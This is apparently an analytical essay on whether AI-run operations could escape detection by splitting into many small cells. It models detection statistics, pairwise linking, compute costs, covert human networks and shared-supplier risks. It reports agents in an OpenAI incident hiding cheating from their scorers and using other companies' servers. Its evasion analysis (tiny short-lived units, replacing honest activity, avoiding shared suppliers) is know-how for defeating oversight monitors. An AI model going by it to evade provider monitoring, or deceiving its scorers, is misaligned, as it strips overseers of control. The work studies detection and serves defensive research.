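The largest group of agents in the table also has the shortest time to notice, as Ngo would expect. But the table gives times for only three separate AI-run operations, and two of those times are upper limits. Even if size had no effect, the largest of three operations would have a one-in-three chance of being noticed fastest.

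The pattern also depends on how one measures size. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but had only one main victim, whereas the Mexican campaign had nine targets and ran for weeks. By number of victims, the Hugging Face attack was the smaller operation, and it may have been found sooner.

The observers differed too. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools for sorting alerts, and many organisations have neither. In a single operation, the victim noticed the agents in less than two and a half days, while the operator took about nine days to recognise them despite having much fuller records. The agents also used a server and a storage account belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI does not report that anyone at either company raised the alarm.

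Most of OpenAI's agents were not trying to stay hidden for long. OpenAI found that they tried to conceal their cheating from the software that scored them, but saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small passages that an agent had successfully falsified. Agents trying to pass a test don't need to go unnoticed for as long as spies who want to read a government's email for a year. The intrusion at Hugging Face may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a victim would notice an AI-run operation of the same size that was trying to stay hidden for long.

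A more basic problem is that the table, like the scandals Grimes used, includes only cases that somebody discovered. Suppose ten AI-run intrusions begin on the same day. Victims discover four of them within three days, and the other six are still running a year later. The median dwell time of the known cases would be three days at most, although most of the intrusions had gone unnoticed for a year. If the six hidden ones were also the smallest, size would seem to make no difference, because there would be no known small cases to compare with the large ones.

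Mandiant's median has the same limitation, and it covers only cases that Mandiant investigated. Long intrusions can be hard to measure even after discovery. Kutscher notes that some intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. An investigator who arrives on day 400 may have no record of the first 310 days, and so may be unable to tell when the intrusion began or how large it was at the start.

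## How splitting changes the statistics of detection

Known cases leave out the best-hidden operations, but a statistical model can show what an observer could detect under certain assumptions, and how much that changes when the assumptions are wrong.

### One operation among a million accounts

Suppose a model provider measures the activity of *n* accounts over a day and subtracts the amount it expects from each. For an honest account, the remainder is noise with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. An operation adds a total excess *A* and divides it equally among *k* of the accounts, so each of those shows *A*/*k* plus its own noise.

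The model assumes that:

- the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve;
- each account's noise is independent of every other's;
- the provider knows the normal average exactly;
- the operation's activity comes on top of honest activity and does not replace it.

Per-unit detection flags every account above a threshold. Some honest accounts are high by chance, and the more accounts there are, the higher the highest will be. The threshold therefore has to rise with *n*:

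threshold ≈ *σ*√(2 ln *n*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With *n* = 1,000,000 and *σ* = 1, the threshold is 5.26, and honest accounts cause a false alarm about once every two weeks. An account whose excess equals the threshold has a 50% chance of crossing it.

A total test adds up all *n* results instead. Independent noise mostly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of only *σ*√*n*, or 1,000 in this example. The operation raises the total by *A*, regardless of *k*. If the provider sounds an alarm at three standard deviations, it can reliably detect an excess of 5,000 but not one of 500.

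| Total excess *A* | Accounts *k* | Excess per account | Per-unit test | Total test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 50 | Flags all ten | 0.5 standard deviations, no alarm |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | Flags about 40 | 0.5, no alarm |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | Almost certainly flags none | 0.5, no alarm |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | Flags all 100 | 5, alarm |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | Almost certainly flags none | 5, alarm |

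Splitting defeats per-unit detection in the third and fifth rows, where each account has the same small excess. The total test detects only the larger of these two operations and does not identify the accounts responsible.

If *σ* is 100 requests a day, the smaller operation sends 50,000 extra requests a day, or 50 from each of its 1,000 accounts.

### The square-root laws

In this model, the largest excess that can escape the total test grows with the square root of *n*. With 100 times as many accounts, an operation can be only ten times as large and still escape the test, so its share of all activity has to shrink.

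Research on steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, found a similar law. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) models a suspect who hides data in some of his *N* pictures. An observer has a detector that estimates, with some random error, how full of hidden data each picture is, and must decide whether the collection contains any hidden data.

Ker compared several ways to combine the estimates:

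- Averaging them works equally well however the suspect divides the data, like the total test above.
- Counting the estimates above zero ignores how large they are, so the suspect does best to fill a few pictures completely.
- A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the estimates fit a collection with hidden data and one without. Against this test, the suspect should spread a small amount over every picture but pack a large amount into as few as possible.

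Splitting is therefore not always the best way to hide, even in theory. If the errors are well-behaved, the amount of data that can go undetected by any of these tests grows with √*N*.

Ker checked this on 14,000 photographs with tens of millions of simulated hidings and detections. When hidden data filled 1% of the collection's capacity, detection was unreliable with ten pictures but much better with 100. At 0.3% it was similarly unreliable with 100 pictures, and at 0.1% with 1,000. In all three unreliable cases *B*√*N* is about 0.03, where *B* is the share of capacity used and *N* is the number of pictures, as a square-root law would predict. Reliability improved quickly as *N* grew beyond these values.

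*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar law for radio. A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens for a signal. The sender and receiver share a secret code, and all the channels have normally distributed noise. In *n* uses of the channel, the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* while the warden does little better than guessing whether a transmission is taking place.

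"Close to guesswork" means that the sender can keep the sum of the warden's false-alarm and miss rates above 1 − *ε* for any chosen *ε*. Guessing gives a sum of 1. If *ε* is 0.1 and the warden and receiver have equally noisy channels, the method in Bash and colleagues' proof delivers about 100 bits in a million uses and 1,000 bits in 100 million. If the sender tries to exceed the square-root rate, then as *n* grows either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the signal or the receiver can no longer read it reliably. To detect the signal, the warden needs only a meter that measures total power and needs no knowledge of the code.

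The two laws have the same mathematical cause, which also explains the result for accounts. Relative entropy measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. For a small excess *δ* in normal noise it is *δ*²/(2*σ*²), so halving the excess cuts the evidence to a quarter. If an operation spreads *A* evenly over all *n* accounts, each has an excess of *A*/*n*, and the evidence adds up to

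*n* × (*A*/*n*)² / (2*σ*²) = *A*² / (2*nσ*²)

To keep this constant as *n* grows, *A* can grow only as fast as √*n*.

### More days of records

In the radio problem, *n* counts observations over time. An operation that runs every day also adds observations each day. Over *T* days, its total excess grows in proportion to *T*, while independent noise grows only with √*T*.

After 100 days, each account in the operation that escaped both tests (*A* = 500, *k* = 1,000) has an excess of 50 against noise of 10, or five standard deviations. The per-unit test would flag about 400 of these accounts. In the total test, the excess is 50,000 against noise of 10,000, which is also five standard deviations.

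This favours Ngo's side of the 2024 debate, because an operation has to keep working to persist, and its work adds to the evidence. But the calculation assumes that an honest account's noise changes independently each day. An honest customer who always uses more than the provider expects will look more suspicious every day. If the operation replaces its accounts every few days, no single account builds up a long record, though the total across accounts still does.

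### Exceptions to the laws

The square-root laws apply only if a hidden signal changes what the observer sees. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the law for a broad class of channels and calculates the exact constants. The proof assumes that the sender cannot imitate silence by mixing other signals, because the observer could not detect a perfect imitation. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites another exception, in which a sender hides a message in the timing of items in a queue. If the sender and receiver share enough secret key, the hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of uses.

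An AI-run operation could likewise replace honest activity instead of adding to it. If agents inside a lawful company stop doing their assigned work and use the same amount of inference for something else, *A* is zero. Neither the per-unit test nor the total test can then detect the agents from volume, though their prompts or connections might still reveal them.

The exponent in the law also depends on what each side knows. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) shows that the exponent, as well as the constant, can change when the sender and warden use different detectors.

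### Errors in the assumed average

The total test needs a very precise baseline. Suppose the provider's assumed average is too low by 0.005*σ* per account, which is half a request a day if *σ* is 100 requests a day. Over a million accounts, the error adds up to 5,000*σ*, the same signal as the larger operation in the table.

More accounts make this problem worse, because the error in the total grows with *n* and the noise only with √*n*. The same error shifts the total by half a standard deviation with 10,000 accounts, five with a million, and 50 with 100 million, so the total test ends up detecting the provider's own mistake.

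Ker ran into this problem with real pictures. His detector had an average error of 0.00018 on the photographs in his main experiment, but errors of 0.005 or more were common on some other kinds of image. Large collections of those images produced many false alarms, because a constant error looks the same as a little hidden data in every picture. Calibrating the detector on the right kind of picture solved the problem, but an observer may not know which kind that is.

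Ker considered two other remedies. The observer can subtract the largest plausible error, but then cannot detect anything smaller. The observer can also treat the average as unknown and look for a group of pictures that stands apart from the rest, which works only if the suspect left most pictures alone. This second remedy performs poorly for the 10,000 accounts with an excess of 0.5 each, because those accounts would increase the variance across all accounts by about 0.25%, which is only 1.75 standard deviations even if the provider knew the normal variance exactly.

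Yesterday's average is an unreliable baseline because legitimate demand changes from day to day, and if the operation was already running yesterday, the comparison cancels out its excess.

### When honest accounts move together

Those changes in demand violate the assumption of independence. A new product, a holiday or an outage can affect many customers at once. If each pair of accounts has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

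*σ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

A correlation of 0.0001 would be almost impossible to notice between two accounts. Across a million accounts, it raises the standard deviation of the total from 1,000 to about 10,050, so the excess of 5,000 falls from five standard deviations to 0.5. When shared changes dominate the noise, the excess that can stay hidden grows in proportion to *n*, so the square-root law describes an observer with an unusually good baseline.

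Heavy tails, which make extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, weaken per-unit detection more than the averaging test. The errors of Ker's detector had such heavy tails that their variance was infinite. If honest accounts followed the distribution he fitted, the highest of a million would typically be about 3,000 times its scale, compared with about five times *σ* for a normal distribution. A very active account would then be much weaker evidence of an operation. With Ker's estimates, a collection 100 times as large could hide about 17 times as much data from the averaging test, instead of ten times as much.

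### Higher criticism

When the split falls between a few very active accounts and many slightly active ones, an observer can count the accounts with moderately high activity and compare that count with the number expected by chance. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

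Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed this into a test with many cut-offs. For each cut-off, *α* is the probability that an honest unit exceeds it, and the score is

√*n* × (share of units above the cut-off − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

The higher-criticism statistic is the highest score over a range of cut-offs, so the observer does not need to know how many illicit units there are or how large their excess is. Searching many cut-offs also raises the score that chance alone produces, to roughly 2.3 for a million units by Donoho and Jin's formula.

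One of their simulations matches the scale of the example here, with a million units of which 1,000 have an excess of 2.04. The total test reaches only about two standard deviations, and per-unit detection has a roughly even chance of flagging at least one unit. The expected counts at three lower cut-offs are more informative.

| Cut-off | Honest units above it | Illicit units above it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
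| 2.04 | About 20,900 | 500 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 232 | 72 | 4.7 |
| 4.07 | 23 | 21 | 4.3 |

The best cut-off is well above the illicit units' own average, because honest units become rare faster than illicit ones as the cut-off rises. At a cut-off of 3.5, the observer would expect 233 units if all were honest, but finds about 304. This is strong evidence that illicit units exist, but only 24% of the units above the cut-off are illicit, and more than 900 of the 1,000 illicit units are below it. The provider has reason to investigate, but if it banned all 304 accounts, most of those banned would be honest customers.

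Donoho and Jin also worked out when detection is possible. They wrote the share of illicit units as *n*^(−*β*) and the excess of each as *σ*√(2*r* ln *n*). For very large *n*, higher criticism succeeds if

- *r* > *β* − 1/2, when *β* is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- *r* > (1 − √(1 − *β*))², when *β* is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary every test fails, even one designed with *β* and *r* known in advance. With 100 illicit units in a million, *β* is 2/3 and the excess per illicit unit must exceed 2.15*σ* for detection to be possible. With ten illicit units, it must exceed 3.11*σ*. These are limits for very large samples, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary the test may need an enormous number of units. They also identify a region where an observer can detect that illicit units exist but cannot tell which ones they are.

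When more than about √*n* units are illicit, or 1,000 in a million, the total test becomes competitive with higher criticism. For the operation with 10,000 accounts and an excess of 5,000, higher criticism scores about 4.1 and the total test scores 5.

Higher criticism has the same weakness as the total test, because its usual form requires the observer to know the distribution of honest units' activity. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops alternatives for when this distribution is unknown. But according to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), these alternatives still assume that the distribution is symmetric. Account activity is rarely symmetric, since a customer can make far more requests than average but cannot make fewer than zero.

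Providers also have several measurements for each account, such as spending, timing and location. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give the best possible test in such cases.

### A total test on eight years of logins

The closest real example comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), Javed and Paxson searched eight years of login records, covering more than 4,000 users, for attackers who guessed passwords from many computers with only a few attempts from each.

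They first removed computers that failed 20 or more times in an hour on one server without succeeding, which a per-unit test catches easily. Then they divided the remaining password logins into batches of 100 and counted the failures in each, whoever was responsible. The average was seven. Their detector keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + failures − 7 − 5)

The 5 allows for ordinary variation. With seven failures per batch, the score stays near zero. With 17, it rises by 5 each time and passes the alarm threshold of 20 on the fifth batch, after about a day.

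The detector found dozens of distributed attacks, and Javed and Paxson say a test on individual computers would have missed all of them. The longest large attack lasted about six weeks. But with these settings, the total test would not detect an attacker who averaged about 45 attempts a day, no matter how many computers took part.

The records also show that login failures are not independent. If every login had an independent 7% chance of failing, the number of failures per 100 logins would have a standard deviation of 2.6, but the actual figure was 4.2. Some users make more mistakes than others, and someone who has forgotten a password is likely to fail again. Javed and Paxson therefore used a wider distribution.

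Even the wider distribution may underestimate false alarms. It predicts one every 3,720 batches, which Javed and Paxson translate into two a year, or 16 over the eight years. But at their rate of five batches a day, 3,720 batches take about two years, so the prediction should be about four false alarms, and they found 12. Their records show that the failure rate changed from year to year, which might explain part of the gap.

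After the detector raised an alarm, the researchers still had to work out which computers had taken part. They excluded users with a history of successful logins, then looked for computers that had tried the same servers or usernames. They did some of this by hand. They argue that such rules of thumb are almost unavoidable, because an observer who could confidently recognise each participant would not have needed a test based on totals. About half of the large attacks also appeared at other sites, with an average overlap of about 70% in the attacking computers. Project Aurora's simulated banks likewise detected more when they pooled their records.

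### Links between pairs

The number of pairs among an operation's units grows much faster than the number of units. With *k* units there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. If an observer can link each pair with an independent chance *q*, then

chance of at least one link = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

| Units | Pairs | At least one link if *q* = 0.001 | At least one link if *q* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
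| 10 | 45 | 4.4% | 0.045% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99.3% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | Nearly 100% | 99.3% |

A shared card, a similar prompt or similarities between copies of the same model could link two units. An operator that uses ten times as many units has to make each pair about 100 times less likely to be linked to keep the chance of any link constant.

Each link exposes only two units. With 100 units and *q* = 0.001, the observer expects about five links, which involve at most ten units. Links start to join most of an operation only when the average unit has more than one link, which at *q* = 0.001 requires more than 1,000 units. With 2,000 units, the largest connected group would contain about 80% of the operation.

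Comparing every pair also produces false links, as on Moltbook. A million accounts form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so a method that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion would produce about 500 false links. If the operation has 100 accounts and *q* = 0.001, it would produce about 5 true links, so only about 1% of all links would be correct. With 1,000 accounts, it would produce about 500 true links, so about half of all links would be correct.

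Clusters are more reliable than single pairs. In the 1,000-account example, chains in which one account is linked to two others would occur about 500 times inside the operation and only about 0.5 times by accident. SynchroTrap applied this principle more strictly, treating only groups of at least 200 accounts as malicious. With 100 accounts and *q* = 0.001, however, the operation would also produce only about 0.5 chains, so clusters do not help much against small operations.

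These calculations again assume independence. If 1,000 honest people share one university address and the method links everyone at that address, it creates 499,500 false links in a single cluster.

Links within an operation are not independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator has made a mistake that raises *q* to 0.002, and that otherwise *q* is zero. The average *q* is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one link among 100 units falls from 99.3% to 50%. If the mistake occurs, the observer gets about ten links, twice as many as if links were independent.

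### What decides whether splitting works

Linking can also make a total test more powerful by narrowing the search. In a population of a million accounts, the operation with *A* = 500 and *k* = 1,000 raises the total by only 0.5 standard deviations. If other evidence narrows the search to 10,000 accounts that include all of the operation's, the noise in their total falls to 100 and the same excess is five standard deviations. An error in the average would then have to be 0.05 per account to produce the same excess, compared with 0.0005 before.

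The provider must narrow the search using evidence other than the activity itself. Out of a million honest accounts, the 1,000 most active would have a combined excess of about 3,400 by chance, which is larger than the operation the provider is looking for.

Wijk imagined an operation of dozens or hundreds of cells, and at that size the total test is almost useless. Suppose each of 200 cells uses one account with an excess of 2*σ*. Per-unit detection has only about an 11% chance of flagging even one of them on a given day, and the total test reaches just 0.4 standard deviations. To trigger the total test at three standard deviations, each cell would need an excess of 15*σ*, and per-unit detection would already have caught them.

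Unless the cells run long enough for evidence to build up, their secrecy depends mainly on whether anyone can link them. The 200 cells form 19,900 pairs. If the probability *q* of linking any given pair is 0.001, at least one link is almost certain, but if *q* is 0.00001, the chance is only 18%. No one has measured *q* for competent AI agents that try to stay separate.

In larger operations with thousands of units, the total activity may be visible and the links between units may form clusters. Observers have the greatest advantage when honest behaviour is stable, records cover a long period and several providers pool them. Splitting works best when the operation is small compared with ordinary changes in demand, its units are short-lived and share few rare details, and each observer sees only some of them.

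## What splitting costs the operation

Small units with little in common are the hardest to find, but each one needs a model to run on, an identity, a way to pay its bills and some labour to keep it going. These requirements limit how finely an operation can split.

### The smallest unit that can run a large model

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. In the 2024 forum debate, one participant estimated that a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) would be split across 20 servers with eight H100 chips each. At one byte each, the parameters take up 10 terabytes, and each server has 640 gigabytes of memory.

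The servers would work as a pipeline. The first runs the model's early layers and passes its result for each token to the second, and so on. In the estimate this result is a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. A connection of 1 gigabyte a second can therefore carry

tokens per second = 1,000,000,000 / 32,768 ≈ 30,500

The participant halved this to 15,000 to be realistic, and assumed that the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token and does two calculations per parameter. Each server then does 2 × 10 trillion / (4 × 20), or 250 billion, calculations per token. At 15,000 tokens a second, its chips would be about 20% to 25% busy. The participant thought such a connection would probably be fast enough, but might be a severe bottleneck for models that use a smaller share of their parameters.

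The leading open models of 2026 do use a much smaller share, but they also need less memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model fits on one server with eight H200s. DeepSeek's smaller version, V4 Flash, would fit on a single B300 if it needs as much memory per parameter as Pro.

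| Model | Parameters | Used for each token | Memory for the parameters | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 10 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 10 TB | 20 servers with eight H100s each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | At least 1.4 TB | One server with eight B300s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | About 0.9 TB | One server with eight H200s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | About 0.15 TB | Probably one B300 chip |

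An operation with only H100s could spread Kimi K3 over three servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the length of each token's list as 7,168 numbers. The same connection could therefore carry about 70,000 tokens a second after halving, and the chips would be about 30% busy. But layers in Kimi K3 also use up to eight stored results from earlier layers. If the servers had to pass on all of these too, each token would need up to nine times as much traffic, and the chips would be only about 3% busy.

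Distance also limits how fast each agent can write. If the three servers were in different cities and each transfer took 50 milliseconds, a token would take at least 150 milliseconds, and no agent could write more than seven tokens a second. In a vLLM test, 16 closely connected chips produced 118 tokens a second for one user. A pipeline can serve many slow agents at once, so the delay matters less for work that can wait.

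Much weaker machines can also share a model. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) studies pipelines of distant servers that may have only a few gigabytes of chip memory each. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) designs a system for slow internet connections and treats communication as the main problem. In both approaches, the machines depend on each other. They have to exchange data for every token, so their traffic links them, and the pipeline stops if one disappears without a replacement.

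At the B300 price used earlier, an eight-chip server costs about $55,000 a month. It could support about 460 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the benchmark's rate, though probably fewer in practice because the benchmark used a full rack. The table shows the effect of splitting 1,000 worker-equivalents into units that each keep their own server.

| Units | Worker-equivalents per unit | Servers | Monthly rent |
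|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | $166,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | $555,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 200 | $11.1 million |

With 200 units, almost 99% of the capacity is idle. An operation of 92,000 worker-equivalents would fill all 200 servers, so one that large loses little by splitting 200 ways. A small operation could rent each server for only eight hours a month, run many copies at once and pay about $600 per unit. That would suit a batch of research but not a fraud in which victims expect prompt replies.

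Separate servers also repeat some work. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a set of instructions or a description of tools, vLLM can process that text once and store the result for later requests. Units that share no storage must each process it themselves.

### Agents that consist of text files

An agent doesn't need its own copy of a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* examines agents like those built with OpenClaw, a free program that gives a language model tools and a memory. These agents differ from one another in about 50 kilobytes of text files. The program itself is public, and the agent relies on a model that a company runs elsewhere for its reasoning. Copying the agent means uploading its text files to another server, which takes about a second, and starting the program there. The model files for DeepSeek V4 Pro are about 18 million times as large as those text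 files.

These units are cheap to create, and some hosting companies offer small servers for free. The work itself may cost more, since in the earlier comparison Claude's prices were about 40 times the rent of fully used chips. Cheaper models would narrow that gap.

Small units are also hard to notice. To a hosting company, an agent that uses an outside provider's language model looks like any other web application that does the same. But it depends on more outsiders than an agent that runs its own model, and *Personality Self-Replicators* identifies several ways to stop it. The hosting company can shut down its server, the model provider can refuse its requests, and payment companies can cut off its money. Defenders may also find a security flaw in the program that all the copies use.

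According to the post, shutting down an agent could range from simple to very difficult. An agent can switch to another model provider, and the hardest to shut down would be one using an open model on a network with no central host. The post compares the threat to computer viruses such as Emotet, a family of criminal software. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

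### Costs that rise with the number of units

Each unit that deals separately with outside companies needs its own accounts and means of payment. A person or an agent has to renew the server, answer the bank's questions and keep up with security updates. Sharing this work among units creates links between them.

Suppose every unit needs two worker-equivalents for security, regardless of size. An undivided operation of 1,000 worker-equivalents uses 0.2% of its labour for security. If it splits into 200 cells of five, it uses 40%, or 400 worker-equivalents.

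AI makes this loss much easier to bear. At the earlier rent of $121 a month each, 400 worker-equivalents cost about $48,000 a month, while 400 people would cost $400,000 even at $1,000 each. This supports Wijk's assumption that each cell could have enough labour to work out its own security, as long as cells can get inference at close to full-server prices.

Cells that work separately also repeat one another's research and mistakes. If one cell learns that a bank has tightened its checks, the other 199 may each lose an account before learning the same thing. A shared memory would prevent this, but whoever found it could learn about every cell that used it. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised helped them work together and later helped investigators reconstruct what they had done.

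### The best number of units

A simple model shows how these costs limit splitting. Suppose an operation earns *V* a month and divides its work equally among *k* units. Each unit costs *F* a month to maintain, whatever its size. If observers would find the undivided operation with probability *c*, assume that they find each unit with probability *c*/*k*, because it is smaller. A unit that they find loses its income for the month, *V*/*k*. Then

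total cost = *Fk* + *k* × (*c*/*k*) × (*V*/*k*) = *Fk* + *cV*/*k*

The first term rises with the number of units and the second falls. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at *k* = √(*cV*/*F*).

Links between units add another cost. If observers link each pair with probability *q*, and each link exposes two units, the expected loss is *q* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 × 2*V*/*k*, or *qV*(*k* − 1). This assumes that links are rare enough not to expose the same unit twice. Each extra unit now costs *F* + *qV*, so

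best number of units = √(*cV* / (*F* + *qV*))

The table assumes that the operation earns $2 million a month and that *c* is 50%.

| Cost of maintaining a unit | No links | *q* = 0.0001 | *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a month, such as an agent on a small server | 100 units | 58 | 22 |
| $1,000 a month | 32 | 29 | 18 |
| $55,000 a month, a unit with its own eight-chip server | 4 | 4 | 4 |

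When *q* is 0.001, the risk of links costs as much as an extra $2,000 a month per unit. Better linking therefore deters splitting most when units are cheap. Units with their own servers are so expensive that the operation would have only a few anyway.

The result depends heavily on how observers find units. If a bank checks every customer's identity equally carefully, a small unit may be as likely to fail the check as a large one. The expected loss is then *cV* however many units there are, and splitting only adds cost. If observers ignore every unit below a certain size, the operation gains by splitting until its units fall below that size, and loses money if it splits further.

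### Efficiency and security in human networks

Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) described a trade-off between efficiency and security in human groups, because contact helps members work together but lets the capture of one lead to others. They studied a map of the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which additional conspirators improved communication while the hijackers remained less visible. *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007) summarises their argument that groups able to wait longer before acting tend to have more secure structures.

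A group that has to earn money every week cannot wait long between actions, so its members need more contact with each other. An AI-run fraud ring with a monthly compute bill is more like a drug ring in this respect. Agents that only had to survive until some later date could operate with less contact.

*Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) reconstructs a Montreal drug ring from its intercepted communications. Over a two-year investigation, police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. The ring needed these communications to operate, and investigators used them to learn how it was organized. A model provider that leaves a suspicious account open for a while might also learn more than one that bans it at once, although the account can do more harm in the meantime.

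### A model of secrecy and information

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers turned the trade-off into mathematics in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), which they published in a journal the next year. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas. A network has *n* members, some of whom have direct links. Its information score is

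*I* = *n*(*n* − 1) / (sum of the distances between members)

The distance from one member to another is the smallest number of links between them, and the sum counts each pair in both directions. If everyone has a direct link to everyone else, *I* is 1. The secrecy score is

*S* = sum over all members of *α* × *u*

where *α* is the chance that a given member is the one observers find, and *u* is the share of the network that stays hidden afterwards. The best network has the highest value of *S* × *I*.

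In the simplest case, observers are equally likely to find any member, and each of that member's links exposes the member at the other end with probability *p*. A network of ten members scores 0.9 × (1 − *p*) if all of them are directly linked to each other, and 0.5 − 0.1*p* if they form a star, in which nine members are linked only to the tenth. The fully connected network scores higher when *p* is 0.2 (0.72 to 0.48), and the star scores higher when *p* is 0.8 (0.42 to 0.18). Their scores are equal when *p* is 0.5, as they are for any network of more than two members. Lindelauf and colleagues showed that, under these assumptions, one of these two structures always has the highest score.

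The best network structure changes if members with more links are easier to find and, once found, expose all their contacts. The member at the centre of a star network is then a liability, and the best structures look like rings, wheels or loosely connected cells.

Crossley points out that the structures of real networks vary with their strategies for secrecy and the conditions in which they form. McMillan, Felmlee and Braines (2019) studied 11 Islamic extremist groups in *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* and found that the groups became better connected as they prepared for an attack, with the most central members gaining even more links. The need to act together seems to have outweighed the need for secrecy, even though discovery would have harmed the groups most at that point.

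### Why copies of an agent are different

In the model, two cells with no link between them are infinitely far apart, so the information score of the whole network is zero. This makes sense for people who have to talk to agree on a plan, but it fits copies of an agent badly because they can start with the same goals, skills and instructions. Two hundred copies could run the same kind of fraud without exchanging messages.

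*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), by contrast, models a leader who designs a network and chooses where in it to hide. The optimal networks can leave some members isolated while the others form either a ring or a core with a periphery. An AI-run operation could go further and isolate every unit, because its units need less contact to be useful.

Isolation protects AI copies less than it protects people. In the models of human groups, exposure spreads along links, so members with no links are safe when someone else talks. Shared instructions can expose AI copies even if they have never communicated.

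Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, argue that a network's best structure depends on how much information the authorities can extract from a detainee. Sharing information widely makes a group more efficient but also more vulnerable. Investigators can read an AI agent's unencrypted files without interrogating it, but the files reveal nothing about units that they don't mention or resemble.

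Shared knowledge also goes out of date, because each cell changes its files as it learns. After several months, the cells may follow different methods or pursue different aims. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that such changes will favour agents that are good at surviving and spreading, which may not be the ones that do what the operator wanted. Human groups have the same problem. After 2001, al-Qaeda loosened its central control and encouraged affiliates to operate independently, and the 2019 review traces the rise of its rival ISIS to one of its affiliates.

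### What isolated cells can't do

Isolation suits work that divides easily. If 200 isolated cells each earn $10,000 a month from small frauds, together they earn as much as an undivided operation that makes $2 million a month. But they can't pool that money for a large purchase without paying one another or a common account. They would also have to communicate to put 1,000 worker-equivalents on one urgent problem or to agree which of them should attack a target. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained from sharing what they found, whereas isolated cells would each have had to discover it on their own.

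The cells argument is therefore stronger for survival than for power, and Wijk claimed only survival. If the cells later joined for a large task, they would create new links, as the extremist groups did.

### Suppliers in common

Cells that never communicate may still rent servers from the same company, use the same provider's model or keep their money at the same exchange. That shared supplier can compare the cells and may be able to shut them all down.

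Suppose observers have a 50% chance of closing each cell in a given month, independently of the others, and a supplier that all the cells need has a 5% chance of cutting them all off. The chance that no cell survives the month is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^*k*

| Cells | Chance that none survives the month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 200 | 5.0% |

Splitting the operation into ten cells makes it much safer, but increasing the number from ten to 200 adds almost no further safety. A 5% monthly risk compounds to 46% over a year.

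Using several suppliers would reduce this risk, but copies of one model may not spread evenly across them. If 200 cells chose at random among ten hosting companies, each company would have about 20 cells. If the model chose one company 60% of the time, that company would have about 120. Giving each cell plenty of labour would not make these choices independent, because the same model makes all of them. An operator could assign different suppliers to the cells at the start, but a record of those assignments would identify every cell. The money that launched the cells may also have come from one source.

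Running smaller models on cheaper machines could make an operation less dependent on model providers and on the few companies that rent out large AI servers, but its agents would be less capable.
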